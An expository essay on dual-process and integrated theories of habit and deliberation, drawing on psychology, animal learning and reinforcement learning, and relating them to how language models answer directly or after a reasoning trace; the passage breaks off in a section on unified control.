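# Habit and Deliberate Reasoning in Language Models: Two Systems or One Process

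## Habit, deliberation and how a language model answers

The bat-and-ball problem is a short arithmetic question that psychologists use to study the difference between quick and considered answers. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? If the ball costs x dollars, then x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2x = 0.10 and the ball costs 5 cents. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.00, which is only 90 cents more than the ball.

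Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, made this the first of three questions in a test that 3,428 people took, most of them undergraduates. He had several reasons to think that 10 cents occurs even to people who go on to answer correctly. In the margins of the test papers he often found 10 crossed out next to 5, but never the other way round. People who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 percent of people would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent, presumably because they had noticed the trap. People also do far better on a version in which a banana and a bagel together cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The algebra is the same, but people are more likely to calculate the answer with these numbers.

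A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also either answer the problem at once or write out some working first. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) got both kinds of reply by adding a sentence to the question, such as one asking for the shortest possible answer or one suggesting algebra. They made up new problems of the same form, including one about a potato and a camera that together cost $1.40, because the original and its solution were probably in the models' training text, and a model that replies "5 cents" to the original wording may be recalling that solution.

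Psychologists disagree about how people produce habitual and deliberate answers. On a dual-process account, habit or intuition differs in kind from deliberation, and the two rely on separate processes or systems. On an integrated account, one process produces both, depending on context, time, practice or the effort required. The same disagreement now extends to language models, and in both cases it is hard to follow without first distinguishing some terms.

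### Two distinctions that writers often merge

Research on animal learning contrasts habit with goal-directed action. A habit is a response that a familiar cue triggers because of past repetition, and it does not adjust when the value of its outcome changes. A goal-directed action depends on the expectation that it will bring about an outcome and on that outcome's current value. Researchers use outcome devaluation to tell the two apart. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment in which animals learned a simple task, such as pressing a lever, for a reward. The experimenter then paired the reward with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and tested the animals on the task without giving them the reward. The animals therefore could not learn during the test that pressing now produced something unpleasant, and had to rely on what they already knew. Animals with only modest training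 pressed less, as expected if their pressing was goal-directed.

Continued pressing after devaluation is usually interpreted as habit, but it might also mean that the devaluation failed and the animal or person still wants the reward. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that devaluation failed in several experiments on people. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, note that devaluation can confirm goal-directed control but that no comparable test positively detects a habit.

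Research on reasoning draws a different line, between intuition and deliberation. An intuition is a fast answer that someone produces without working through steps. Deliberation means working through steps or considerations that can change the answer. The dual-process literature calls these Type 1 and Type 2, or System 1 and System 2. Writers have attributed many other properties to the two types (unconscious and conscious, biased and correct, associative and rule-based), but critics have shown that these properties do not always occur together. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, accept this criticism and narrow the definition. Type 1 processing runs by itself and does not need working memory, the small store that holds information in mind during a task. Type 2 processing does need it, and supports hypothetical thinking, which means entertaining a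 supposition without taking it as fact. For example, someone might say "suppose the ball costs 10 cents" and then check the difference. Evans and Stanovich treat even speed as a feature that usually accompanies each type, not as part of its definition.

That definition does not refer to the value of an outcome, and the definition of habit does not refer to working memory, yet the two distinctions are often treated as one. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* equates the fast, automatic system with "model-free" learning, in which actions that earned reward become more likely without the learner representing how the world produced the reward. It equates the slow, deliberate system with "model-based" planning, which uses a learned picture of what leads to what. *Behavioral duality in an integrated agent* likewise ties habits to System 1 and goal-directed actions to System 2. Habits do not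 always belong to System 1, nor goal-directed actions to System 2, although the pairing is understandable because many habits are quick and much planning is laborious.

Frederick's example of an intuitive process is recognising your maths teacher as she comes into the room. Recognition is instant and effortless, but it is not a habit in the sense of a response that repetition has tied to a cue regardless of the outcome, and it is hardly an action at all. Evans and Stanovich accordingly treat habits as one of various kinds of autonomous process, and *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* separates habits from other automatic processes such as priming, where one stimulus influences the response to the next. The 10-cent answer is harder to classify. Few people have practised giving that answer to that question, but it may come from a well-practised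 routine of subtracting the smaller sum from the larger.

Deliberation can itself be habitual. A pupil drilled to set up an equation for every word problem might do so even when told that a rough figure is enough. Working through the equation is deliberation, since the steps can change the answer, but the familiar look of the question triggers it. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) defend a general version of this idea in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, describing deliberation as a learned "habit of thought". They use "habit" more loosely than learning researchers do, requiring enough repetition but not insensitivity to the outcome. The pupil's behaviour would count as a habit under either definition.

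Goal-directed choice need not take effort either. In *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training* (2015), Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues had people choose between two images. Each image led 70 percent of the time to its own pair of further images, where a second choice might earn a reward. Suppose the first choice led instead to the other image's usual pair, and the second choice was rewarded. Someone who repeats rewarded choices would pick the same first image again, while someone who uses the structure of the task would switch, because the other image is more likely to lead to that pair. The researchers estimated the mix of the two strategies as a weight w, from 0 for pure repetition to 1 for pure planning. In people new to the task, a demanding side task with numbers lowered w by 0.12 on average. In people who had practised the choice task without the side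 task on the two previous days, adding the side task made no detectable difference to w.

Planning no longer seemed to compete for working memory. Economides and colleagues leave open another explanation, that trained people may have planned at the end of each round and stored the result. Their next choice would then have relied on a stored value, much as a habit does.

### How a language model produces an answer

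A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it turns input into output. In ordinary use, they stay the same while the model answers. Its context is the text available to it at a given moment, which includes the user's question, any instructions, and what the model has written so far.

In one forward pass, the model processes the context through all its layers in one direction and produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the context, and starts the next pass. After the bat-and-ball question and the word "Answer", the most likely continuation might be "10" or "5", and a model that replies immediately commits to one of them within a pass or two.

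A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is intermediate text that the model writes before its final answer. The model generates the trace as it does an answer, token by token and from the same weights, but each line of the trace joins the context. Once the model has written that the bat's price equals the ball's price plus one dollar, later passes can take that equation as input instead of deriving it again. Hagendorff and colleagues compare this to a person working with a notepad.

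They also draw a stronger conclusion, that a quick wrong answer from the models of their time could only have come from something like intuition, since the models had no internal means of deliberating. This does not quite follow from the models' design. A single pass goes through many layers, and a model might carry out several steps of a calculation in them without writing any down. A model's output alone cannot show whether it does this, because the steps would be internal.

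A trace also does not guarantee deliberation in any useful sense. *Domain-Specialized Tree of Thought through Plug-and-Play Predictors* (2026) describes a method in which a small predictor scores partial lines of reasoning so that the system can pursue the promising ones and drop the rest. The method can fail on the bat-and-ball problem. A line that subtracts $1.00 from $1.10 and concludes that the ball costs 10 cents reads smoothly and may get a high score. If it does, the system never explores the correct algebra and gives the intuitive answer along with the steps that led to it.

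Training sets the weights in two main stages. In the first, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and each error adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The weights come to encode patterns that recur in the text, including how people lay out solutions to sums. In the second stage, the model produces whole answers, a person or a program scores them, and the weights change to make high-scoring answers more likely. For a maths problem, the score may depend only on the final figure. If answers that follow a long reasoning trace are right more often, training makes long traces more likely, even though nobody has graded the reasoning itself.

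Before this second stage was introduced, users typically got a reasoning trace by asking for one. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) observes that models trained by reward now write extended reasoning without being asked, as a learned disposition. Much like the drilled pupil, such a model may work through steps because they help, or because it has learned to write steps in response to questions of this kind. The trace could look the same in either case.

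Many developers now offer a thinking mode, a setting in which the model writes a trace before it answers. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) introduced an early example, a single model that answers either almost immediately or after extended thinking. Developers who build on the model can cap its thinking at any number of tokens up to the output limit of 128,000. Anthropic presented reasoning as an integrated capability of the model, comparing the model to the single brain that people use for both quick replies and reflection.

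### Four meanings of "separate systems"

That comparison takes a side in the psychologists' dispute, but it is not obvious which claim it denies. Even Evans and Stanovich, who defend the dual-process account, dropped the labels System 1 and System 2, partly because they suggest that exactly two systems exist, when the intuitive side alone includes many. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision-making in AI, keeps the labels as an organising metaphor but warns against treating them as sharply bounded modules. The phrase "two systems" can refer to at least four claims. Some are compatible with each other, and evidence for one may not support another.

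The strongest claim is *separate machinery*, meaning that different brain regions, or different groups of components inside a model, produce the two kinds of answer. A double dissociation would support it, with damage to one part impairing deliberate answers but not quick ones, and damage to another doing the reverse. The claim would be doubtful if every intervention that harmed one kind of answer harmed the other equally. Psychologists can seldom intervene so directly on people, so Evans and Stanovich rely on time pressure, side tasks that load working memory, brain imaging, and the finding that Type 2 performance goes with cognitive ability while Type 1 performance does not. The side tasks are weaker evidence than they seem because, as Leibo and colleagues point out, repeated interruptions would also disrupt a single network generating a long chain of steps, but not the same network giving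 a short reply.

A more modest claim is that the two are *separate modes of one mechanism*. The same parts run in two distinguishable ways, as when Claude 3.7 Sonnet answers with its thinking mode on or off. (Evans and Stanovich use "mode" more narrowly, for styles of Type 2 thinking such as careful or casual.) Finding that the same components matter in both conditions, and that something definite switches between them, such as an instruction or a setting, would support this claim. Finding a component that is essential with thinking on but idle with it off would count against it. Anthropic's announcement does not settle the question, because it describes how the company built and sells the model, and one set of weights can contain specialised parts, just as one brain can.

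The difference between quick and slow answers may instead lie in what is stored where, with a single mechanism drawing on two stores. Leibo and colleagues distinguish norms that a person has absorbed through repetition from norms that the person can state and must call to mind. In a model, the first kind corresponds to what the weights hold and the second to what the context holds. The natural test is to remove or contradict an instruction in the context. If the behaviour then stops, it depended on the context, but if it continues, it comes from the weights and only further training should change it. If quick and slow answers turned out to draw on the same information from the same place, separate stores could not explain the difference between them. The two stores also don't match quick and slow answers exactly, since Leibo and colleagues hold that a well-practised sequence of reasoning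 steps can itself pass into the weights.

Finally, habit and deliberation may be *two ends of a continuum*, differing only in degree. *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum* suggests that, in the brain, the apparently distinct kinds of behaviour may come from one core neural system that weighs costs against benefits. Gradual change as practice, available time or the allowance of thinking tokens increases, with no point at which a new kind of processing begins, would support this view. An abrupt change would be evidence against it, especially a change in a property that is either present or absent.

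A gradual change in behaviour does not show that habit and deliberation lie on a continuum. Evans and Stanovich answer the continuum objection by arguing that people can vary smoothly in how likely they are to override an intuition while the two types of process remain discrete. The weight w in the experiment by Economides and colleagues is an example. It can take any value between 0 and 1, and under the side task it rose day by day in people who practised with that task, yet the underlying model combines two distinct strategies in varying proportion. To tell a true continuum from a shifting mixture, a researcher has to look at single answers, or at the process that produces them, rather than at averages over many answers.

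## Theories with two separate systems

The psychologists Edward Tolman and Edward Thorndike disagreed about what a rat learns when it presses a lever for food. Tolman believed the rat learns that pressing brings food, while Thorndike believed the lever simply becomes a trigger for pressing. Under Thorndike's "law of effect", a reward strengthens the link between a cue and the response that came before the reward, but the link keeps no record of what the reward was. Drummond and Niv (2024) explain that these views make contradictory predictions about what happens when the rat no longer wants the food, or when pressing no longer produces it. Under Tolman's view, the rat should press less in either case, while under Thorndike's, neither change should make an immediate difference.

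Dual-system theories of habit accept both kinds of learning, so they have to explain what decides between them.

### Dickinson's associative theory

Anthony Dickinson (1985), in *Actions and Habits*, argued that the same activity can be an action or a habit depending on how the animal was trained. Early in training, the animal acts on its knowledge of what the action produces. After long training, links between cues and responses control its behavior instead. Dickinson thought this change happens because, after long training, the animal usually no longer experiences a correlation between how much it presses the lever and how much food it gets, rather than because of repetition itself.

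This correlation depends partly on how the experimenter delivers the food. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of producing food, so a rat that presses twice as fast gets twice as much. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after some time has passed, and the next press collects it. If the wait averages 30 seconds, a rat gets almost two pellets a minute whether it presses 20 or 40 times a minute. Interval training should therefore produce habits sooner than ratio training. Long training can have a similar effect, because the rat settles into a steady rate of pressing, which leaves little variation to correlate with the amount of food it gets.

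Perez and Dickinson (2019) turned this idea into a mathematical model in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*. The goal-directed strength, g, reflects the correlation the animal has experienced between pressing and food. The habit strength, h, rises after a rewarded press and falls after an unrewarded one. The total strength is I × g + h, where I is 1 if the animal wants the food and 0 if devaluation has worked completely. The chance of pressing rises with this total. Suppose g is 0.4 and h is 0.2 early in training. Devaluation then cuts the total from 0.6 to 0.2. If g has fallen to 0.1 and h has risen to 0.6 by the end of training, devaluation cuts the total only from 0.7 to 0.6, and an experimenter would probably call the pressing a habit.

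In this version both systems contribute throughout, but their shares change. Perez and Dickinson chose to add the two contributions because of an earlier experiment in which devaluation reduced pressing in ratio-trained rats but not in interval-trained rats, and left the two groups pressing at about the same rate. They took this remaining pressing to be the habit that both groups had learned. The change in h depends on the gap between the reward and the two systems' combined prediction, so a strong g leaves less for the habit system to learn.

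### Stored values and calculated values

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explained the shift differently. They proposed that the brain relies on whichever system is likely to be more accurate in the circumstances. Both systems come from reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of how to learn good actions from reward. Both estimate Q(s, a), the expected reward from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards.

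The model-free system stores a number for each action and corrects it with experience. Friedel, Koch and colleagues (2014), in *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, use a standard form of the update:

δ = r + Q(next) − Q(current)

new Q(current) = Q(current) + α × δ

Here r is the reward just received, Q(next) is the stored value of the next action, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The difference δ is the prediction error. Suppose a rat must press a lever and then enter a food tray, the food is worth 1, both stored values start at 0, and α is 0.5. On the first trial, pressing the lever brings no food and leads to an action with a stored value of 0, so the lever's value stays at 0. Entering the tray brings food, so its value rises to 0.5. Because each update uses only the reward just received and the stored value of the next action, the food begins to affect the lever's value one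 trial later, raising it to 0.25 on the second trial and 0.5 on the third.

The model-based system learns what leads to what and calculates the value when it needs it:

Q(s, a) = the sum, over each possible next situation s′, of P(s′ given s and a) × the best Q available in s′

If pressing the lever always delivers food to the tray, and entering the tray always yields food worth 1, then pressing is worth 1 × 1 = 1. The rat can work this out as soon as it has learned the two steps.

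If the experimenter devalues the food to 0 after both systems have learned to value the lever at 1, the model-based calculation becomes 1 × 0 = 0. The model-free value stays at 1, because it is a stored number with no information about which food it came from, and only more pressing can change it. Unrewarded presses during the test will lower it, but they will lower it just as much in rats whose food was never devalued, so experimenters compare the two groups.

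Daw and colleagues chose between the two answers by comparing each system's uncertainty, measured as the variance of its estimate. The value with the smaller variance is used, even if it is the lower value. Uncertainty here means ignorance of the true odds, so an animal that knows a lever gives a reward exactly half the time has no uncertainty about the lever's value, even though the result of each press is a matter of chance.

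Calculation tends to control behavior early in training because it makes better use of limited experience. More training improves both estimates, but neither becomes perfectly certain, since the task might change. Daw and colleagues assumed that every step of a calculation adds some error, while looking up a stored value adds none. In their simulations of the lever task, the stored value eventually controlled the lever press, which is two steps from the food, but not entering the tray, which is one step away. When pressing a lever and pulling a chain earned different foods, there was less experience with each action, and calculation kept control at both steps. Daw and colleagues matched these results to patterns in experiments on rats.

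The stored value eventually prevails only because Daw and colleagues assume that planning introduces errors in calculation. They acknowledged that an ideal planner with unlimited computing power would need no second system. On their account, a habit is not an irrational impulse, because both systems pursue the same reward and a stored value can be the better guide when planning is error-prone.

Their model treats the two systems as strictly separate, and they defended this with evidence from rats with brain damage. Damage to one region leaves well-trained lever pressing sensitive to devaluation of the reward, while damage to another makes even modestly trained pressing insensitive to it. They still called strict separation a simplification, because the circuits involved are intertwined, and suggested that a planner might search a few steps ahead and then use stored values for the rest.

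Later models often replace the contest with a weighted mixture, which Daw and colleagues had mentioned as an option:

Q = w × Q(model-based) + (1 − w) × Q(model-free)

If the calculated value has a weight of w = 0.7, the devalued lever is worth 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Under the contest rule, it would be worth either 0 or 1 on each press. An average of 0.3 could therefore come from a rat that blends the two values before every press, or from one that uses the calculated value for 70 percent of its presses and the stored value for the rest. The weight also explains less than the contest rule does, because researchers usually estimate it from a person's choices. It describes how much planning those choices reflect, but not why the person planned that much.

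The mixture model that Friedel and colleagues used does not fully separate the two systems. They fitted it to a task with two successive choices. The model's planner calculates the value of the first choice from the likely second choices, but it takes the values of those second choices from the model-free system. If the reward lost its value, the planner would not adjust until the person had experienced the reward again. Planning in this sense means using the structure of the task, which is not quite the same as responding to the outcome's current value. Friedel and colleagues found that people who planned more also responded more to devaluation, but they started with only 18 men, and the result provides little evidence about whether the remaining behaviour was model-free.

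### Habits that store no reward

One problem with model-free learning as a theory of habit is that it depends on reward, whereas a habit is supposed to be independent of its outcome. Model-free learning stores values that summarize past reward and selects actions by their expected reward. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* gives the example of a dog that gets a treat whenever it obeys an order. The treats make the dog more likely to obey, even after they stop, but it has still learned this behavior entirely from reward.

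Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, removed reward from the habit system. In their model, taking an action in a situation directly strengthens the tendency to take it there again. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* gives a simple rule of this kind. Every action has a habit strength H that starts at 0.5. After each choice, H for the chosen action moves a fraction α of the way towards 1, and H for the alternatives moves the same fraction towards 0. With α = 0.2, pressing a lever once raises its H to 0.6 and pressing it again raises H to 0.68, whether or not food arrives.

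This theory and the model-free one both predict that a habit will survive devaluation, so devaluation doesn't distinguish them. But when someone repeats an action without reward, its model-free value falls each time, while a habit that depends on repetition alone gets stronger. The difference matters in practice because, as The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) points out, if habits depended on value, learning that the outcome had a new value should be enough to change them.

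In *Habits without Values*, Miller and his co-authors used simulations to show that their model reproduces insensitivity to devaluation and to the loss of an action's control over the outcome, as well as the effect of reward schedules on how fast habits form. The model also explains perseveration, the tendency to repeat a recent choice regardless of its result. Friedel and colleagues' model already contains a term for perseveration, separate from the model-free values. Miller and his co-authors in effect propose that perseveration, an apparent nuisance, is the habit itself. One later experiment, *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, offers support, since its computational modelling found that habits grew through repetition alone.

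Perez and Dickinson granted that Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's model can produce different sensitivity to devaluation after ratio and interval training, but objected that it does so only with arbitrary added assumptions. The theory also needs another system to explain how a useful habit starts. If reward plays no part in strengthening a habit, something else has to select the rewarded action often enough for it to become habitual, and presumably has to oppose the habit later if it becomes harmful. The habit system is simpler than a model-free one, but the theory relies more on goal-directed choice.

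Wood, Mazar and Neal (2022), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, defend a related view of people's everyday habits. They describe habits as associations in memory between a context and a response that was often rewarded there. Once the association has formed, the context brings the response to mind without help from a goal. Their opponents argue that apparent habits still serve goals, perhaps unconscious ones. Wood and her co-authors reply that direct tests for implicit goals, along with evidence from health psychology, neuroscience, animal learning and computational modelling, suggest that habits are independent of goals.

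They call the systems "separate but interacting". A driver who passes the turning to her office on a Saturday may think of taking it even though she is going to the beach. On a weekday the same thought would suit her plans. Her goal does not affect whether she thinks of the turning, but it can affect whether she takes it. This makes their claim harder to test by behaviour alone, because an action that fits a person's goals may still have started as a habit.

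### A default answer and a possible intervention

Theories of reasoning describe a similar division on a different timescale. In Daw and colleagues' theory, planning usually controls behavior early in training, and stored values may take over after many trials. Evans and Stanovich defend a theory they call default-interventionist, which describes what happens within a single problem. Fast Type 1 processing first supplies an intuitive answer, and Type 2 processing may or may not intervene.

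On the bat-and-ball problem, someone may answer 10 cents because it feels right, without checking. Someone who checks will reject that answer but still has to find a better one. Evans and Stanovich treat rejecting the first answer and finding a better one as separate requirements, since a person can suppress a bad intuition and then reason badly. Stanovich divides Type 2 processing into a "reflective" level, which starts the override and varies with a person's habits of mind, and an "algorithmic" level, which carries it out and varies with intelligence. An intelligent person who seldom questions first impressions could therefore do poorly.

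Some other dual-process theorists, such as Steven Sloman, propose that both kinds of processing run in parallel and compete. Evans and Stanovich object that the fast process would then have to wait for the slow one before any conflict between them could be resolved. They also think that working memory is too limited to use on every problem, so people mostly accept the fast process's default answer unless difficulty, novelty and motivation combine to prompt slower reasoning.

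Something must then decide when to intervene. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, argue that a default-interventionist account of habits leads to an infinite regress, because the controller needs a controller of its own. Evans and Stanovich have a partial answer for reasoning. A feeling of rightness comes with the intuitive answer, so it can influence whether someone thinks further without requiring earlier deliberation. People who are confident in an intuition spend less time rethinking it. But on some tasks confidence is unrelated to accuracy, so the feeling is better at explaining when people deliberate than why they would deliberate when they need to.

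### What the critics said, and what the replies concede

Evans and Stanovich open their paper with quotations from critics, then answer them. Keren and Schul complained that two-system theories lack conceptual clarity and asked whether their paired features go together. Osman made a similar objection about automaticity, consciousness and implicit processing. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argued that six either-or features allow 64 combinations, but only two should occur if the features all line up as the theory predicts.

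Evans and Stanovich reply that their definition requires only autonomy for Type 1 processing, and working memory and hypothetical thinking for Type 2. Hypothetical thinking depends on what Stanovich calls "cognitive decoupling", which keeps a supposition separate from beliefs about the world. Evans and Stanovich treat all other features as typical correlates, including speed, consciousness, correctness, abstraction, the use of rules and the link with cognitive ability, and they argue that a counterexample to a correlate does not refute the theory. For example, Type 1 processing can produce right answers in a familiar setting with useful cues, and Type 2 processing can produce biased ones.

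Gigerenzer also accused dual-process theorists of replacing precise theories with vague "surrogates". He and Kruglanski argued that both intuition and deliberation follow rules. Evans and Stanovich accept that much of the terminology is vague. They consider the argument about rules irrelevant, because any process that a computer can model follows rules in some sense, and two different mechanisms can both follow rules.

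In an early set of experiments, 71 percent of people accepted this argument: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but does not follow. Only 10 percent accepted an equally invalid argument with an unbelievable conclusion. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer would say that a rule about believability conflicts with a rule about logic. Evans and Stanovich agree that such a conflict need not involve two processes, since by itself it shows only two influences on the answer. They base their case for two processes on what happens when people have less time or must hold something else in memory. People's answers then become less logical and more influenced by belief, whereas extra difficulty alone might have produced random errors. This does not fully answer Osman's charge that a single system could explain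 the evidence, because a single system might simply fall back on easier rules. Evans and Stanovich reject that reply, citing differences in brain activity and in how the two kinds of answer relate to intelligence.

### Whether the smaller definition is enough

Narrowing the definition protects the theory from many counterexamples, but it also weakens some of the evidence for it. Time pressure can separate the two types only if Type 2 processing is slow, and the narrower definition treats slowness as a correlate rather than a defining feature. It treats the link with cognitive ability the same way. A memory load tests the definition more directly, if researchers have an independent reason to classify the reasoning as Type 2. Otherwise they could reclassify any reasoning that the load did not disrupt as Type 1, and no result would count against the theory.

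Type 1 is also close to being a leftover category. Evans and Stanovich describe it as the assortment of processes that do not meet the definition of Type 2, including emotional regulation, innate modules and well-practised associations. The distinction between the two types can be real and useful without the Type 1 processes having much in common. Stanovich does add a positive claim, that a Type 1 process must run whenever its trigger appears. This gives the category some content, because the claim could be false of some of the processes on the list.

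The boundary is less sharp than the definition suggests. In their table of features, Evans and Stanovich write that Type 1 processing does not require working memory, but in the text they write that it makes "minimal demands" on it, which is a matter of degree. Decoupling looks more like an all-or-nothing property, but it may not always load working memory. If the practised people tested by Economides and colleagues really were planning during the side task, they were simulating consequences with no detectable load on working memory. Their planning would be Type 2 because it involved decoupling, but Type 1 because it placed so little demand on working memory.

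The remaining claim is that one kind of thinking depends on a limited resource, working memory. This claim predicts which tasks a memory load should disrupt and when intelligence should stop affecting performance. In one example from Evans and Stanovich, the link with intelligence largely disappears when a hard logical puzzle has realistic content that points to the answer. They also hold that a true dual-process theory implies distinct cognitive and neurological systems, but the definition cannot establish that these exist. A single process that only sometimes needs to keep intermediate results in working memory would satisfy much of it.

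## Theories with one integrated process

Several theories describe a single process that could produce both habit and deliberation, but they disagree about what the two have in common. Proposals include shared rules, shared goals, and one basic operation behind everything a person does.

### The same rules, fast or slow

In *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles*, Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011) argue that intuitive and deliberate judgments can follow the same rules. This is a stronger claim than saying that both follow rules. Kruglanski calls his one-process approach the "unimodel".

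The bat-and-ball problem can illustrate a one-process theory. One rule is to subtract the stated difference from the total, which gives $1.10 − $1.00 = 10 cents. Another is to subtract and then halve the result, which gives 5 cents. Someone who applies the first rule will be wrong whether they do it at a glance or write it out carefully. Someone who has solved dozens of these puzzles may apply the second rule just as quickly as others apply the first. Speed then reflects how easy or familiar the rule is, while accuracy depends on whether the rule suits the problem.

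The unimodel therefore has to explain how a person comes to use one rule and not another. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer propose that the task and the person's memory first narrow down the rules that could apply. The person then settles on one, depending on how much processing they can manage and how well the rule seems to fit the task. Hurried or distracted people should use easier rules, and should do well when those rules fit the task. A more demanding test would compare people who use the same rule at different speeds. They should make the same mistakes on the same problems, and different mistakes would suggest that more than speed had changed. Matching mistakes would be weaker evidence, since a person and a calculator can follow the same subtraction rule without sharing a mechanism.

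In *The Mythical Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) repeat an older objection that the features assigned to each type of process do not go together. They argue that nobody has shown that they do, and that many processes mix features of both types. A skilled typist, for example, intends to write a particular sentence and can stop at any point, but finds the keys with little effort and without noticing how.

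In *Dual Process Theory*, Bellini-Leite (2022) calls the task of explaining what holds each list of features together the "unity problem". He proposes a solution that keeps both types, hypothesizing that all Type 1 processes rely on the prediction that brain and body carry out as a person deals with the world, and that all Type 2 processes manipulate symbols. If no such solution works, the case for exactly two types is weak. That would not establish a single process, since we would also expect mismatched properties if there were five processes.

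### Habits that serve goals

Habits are the hardest case for a one-process theory because they are usually defined as behavior that doesn't depend on what the person currently wants. Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020) reject that part of the definition in *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*. On such a view, repetition makes the pursuit of a goal automatic, but the action still depends on the goal. A man who keeps making coffee after deciding to give up caffeine may still want the break from work, or he may not have fully registered the change.

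This view predicts that the action will stop once the person has registered the change and no other goal remains, whereas a habit in the strict sense would continue. A researcher can nearly always think of another goal afterwards, so the prediction is testable only if someone names the remaining goal in advance and removes it.

*From Freedom From to Freedom To* defends a more modest claim with the example of Mary, who shifts her position to be more comfortable. Her movement is habitual and has a purpose, though she is not aware of it. The example shows that a lack of awareness does not rule out a goal. It does not show whether Mary would keep shifting if doing so no longer made her comfortable, which is what outcome devaluation tests.

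In *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) propose that a goal-directed process chooses what to do, and that its options include habits, which are sequences of actions that practice has joined into single units. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* gives the example of a regular tea drinker, for whom putting the teabag in the pot, adding hot water and pouring the tea have become the single action of making tea. The drinker will not start if they no longer want tea, but once they have started, they may go through the remaining steps without considering each one.

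If a habit is a fused sequence, a person who makes the habitual first choice in a two-stage task should also make the habitual second choice, because selecting the first has already selected the second. If two systems instead compete, with stored and calculated values compared afresh at each stage, the second choice should not be tied to the first. Dezfouli and Balleine tested these predictions using such a task and concluded in favour of the hierarchy. *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing* (Savalia, Shukla and Bapi, 2016) proposes a similar hierarchy in which plans become habits as attention is withdrawn from them.

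Experiments may also exaggerate how often habits and goals conflict. As the editorial points out, researchers demonstrate a habit most convincingly when it produces something the person does not want, so they design tasks to create that conflict. In ordinary life, habits and goals presumably favor the same action most of the time, without anyone noticing.

### Planning part of the way

Daw and colleagues had suggested that a planner might search a few steps ahead and use stored values for the rest. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, tested whether people do this. In their "plan-until-habit" scheme, a person simulates k steps, adds up the rewards expected along the way, and then adds the stored value of whatever comes next. For k = 2 this gives

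Q(s, a) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ² × Q_habit(s′, a′)

where r₀ and r₁ are the two simulated rewards, s′ and a′ are the situation and action that the simulation reaches, and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With k = 0 the person relies entirely on stored value, and with a large enough k the person plans all the way.

In this scheme, planning can deepen by equal steps while sensitivity to devaluation appears all at once, when the simulation reaches the outcome. Suppose the rat must press a lever and then enter a tray for food, both actions have a stored value of 1, and γ is 1. The experimenter then makes the food worthless. At k = 0, pressing still has its stored value of 1. At k = 1, the rat simulates the press, which brings no food in itself, and then looks up the stored value of entering the tray, so the total is still 1. At k = 2, the simulation reaches the worthless food and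 the total falls to 0. An abrupt change in a devaluation test therefore does not prove that a second system has taken over.

Keramati and colleagues used a task with three stages, so that planning could stop halfway. Each choice at the first two stages led to one place 70 percent of the time and to another 30 percent of the time. One of the four possible end points contained a reward, which stayed there for about five rounds and then moved. After a rewarded round, the depths predict different first choices in the next round:

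| Transitions in the rewarded round | Plans both steps (k = 2) | Plans one step (k = 1) | Stored value only (k = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| common, then common | repeat | repeat | repeat |
| common, then rare | switch | repeat | repeat |
| rare, then common | switch | switch | repeat |
| rare, then rare | repeat | switch | repeat |

Fifteen people had two seconds for each response, another fifteen had 0.7 seconds, and both groups played about 400 rounds. The model that best fitted each group's first choices combined full planning with one-step planning and did not include pure habit. One-step planning had more weight in the hurried group. People were not simply stopping their planning at the first stage, because that stage never contained a reward and so would have given them no reason to prefer either option.

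At the second stage, where only one step remained, the stored value had an average weight of 0.59 in the hurried group and 0.37 in the other group. People who relied more on one-step planning at the first stage also relied more on stored values at the second. A shorter task would have shown only planning and habit, and Keramati and colleagues argue that this is why earlier studies seemed to find two competing systems.

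Their evidence for an intermediate strategy is good for an experiment of this size, but "spectrum" overstates it, because depth could only be 0, 1 or 2 and the best model mixed two of these in different proportions. The scheme also keeps both calculated and stored values, which are learned in different ways. It no longer needs a way to choose which system controls behavior, but it still needs a way to choose how far ahead to plan (k). *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) suggests that a planner should weigh the accuracy it gains by looking further ahead against the extra computation required.

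### One objective, two networks

*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a learner divides into a habitual part and a deliberate part because it compresses its behaviour. A learner that can summarise its successful behaviour briefly should cope better with new tasks, because a short summary has to capture what the old tasks had in common.

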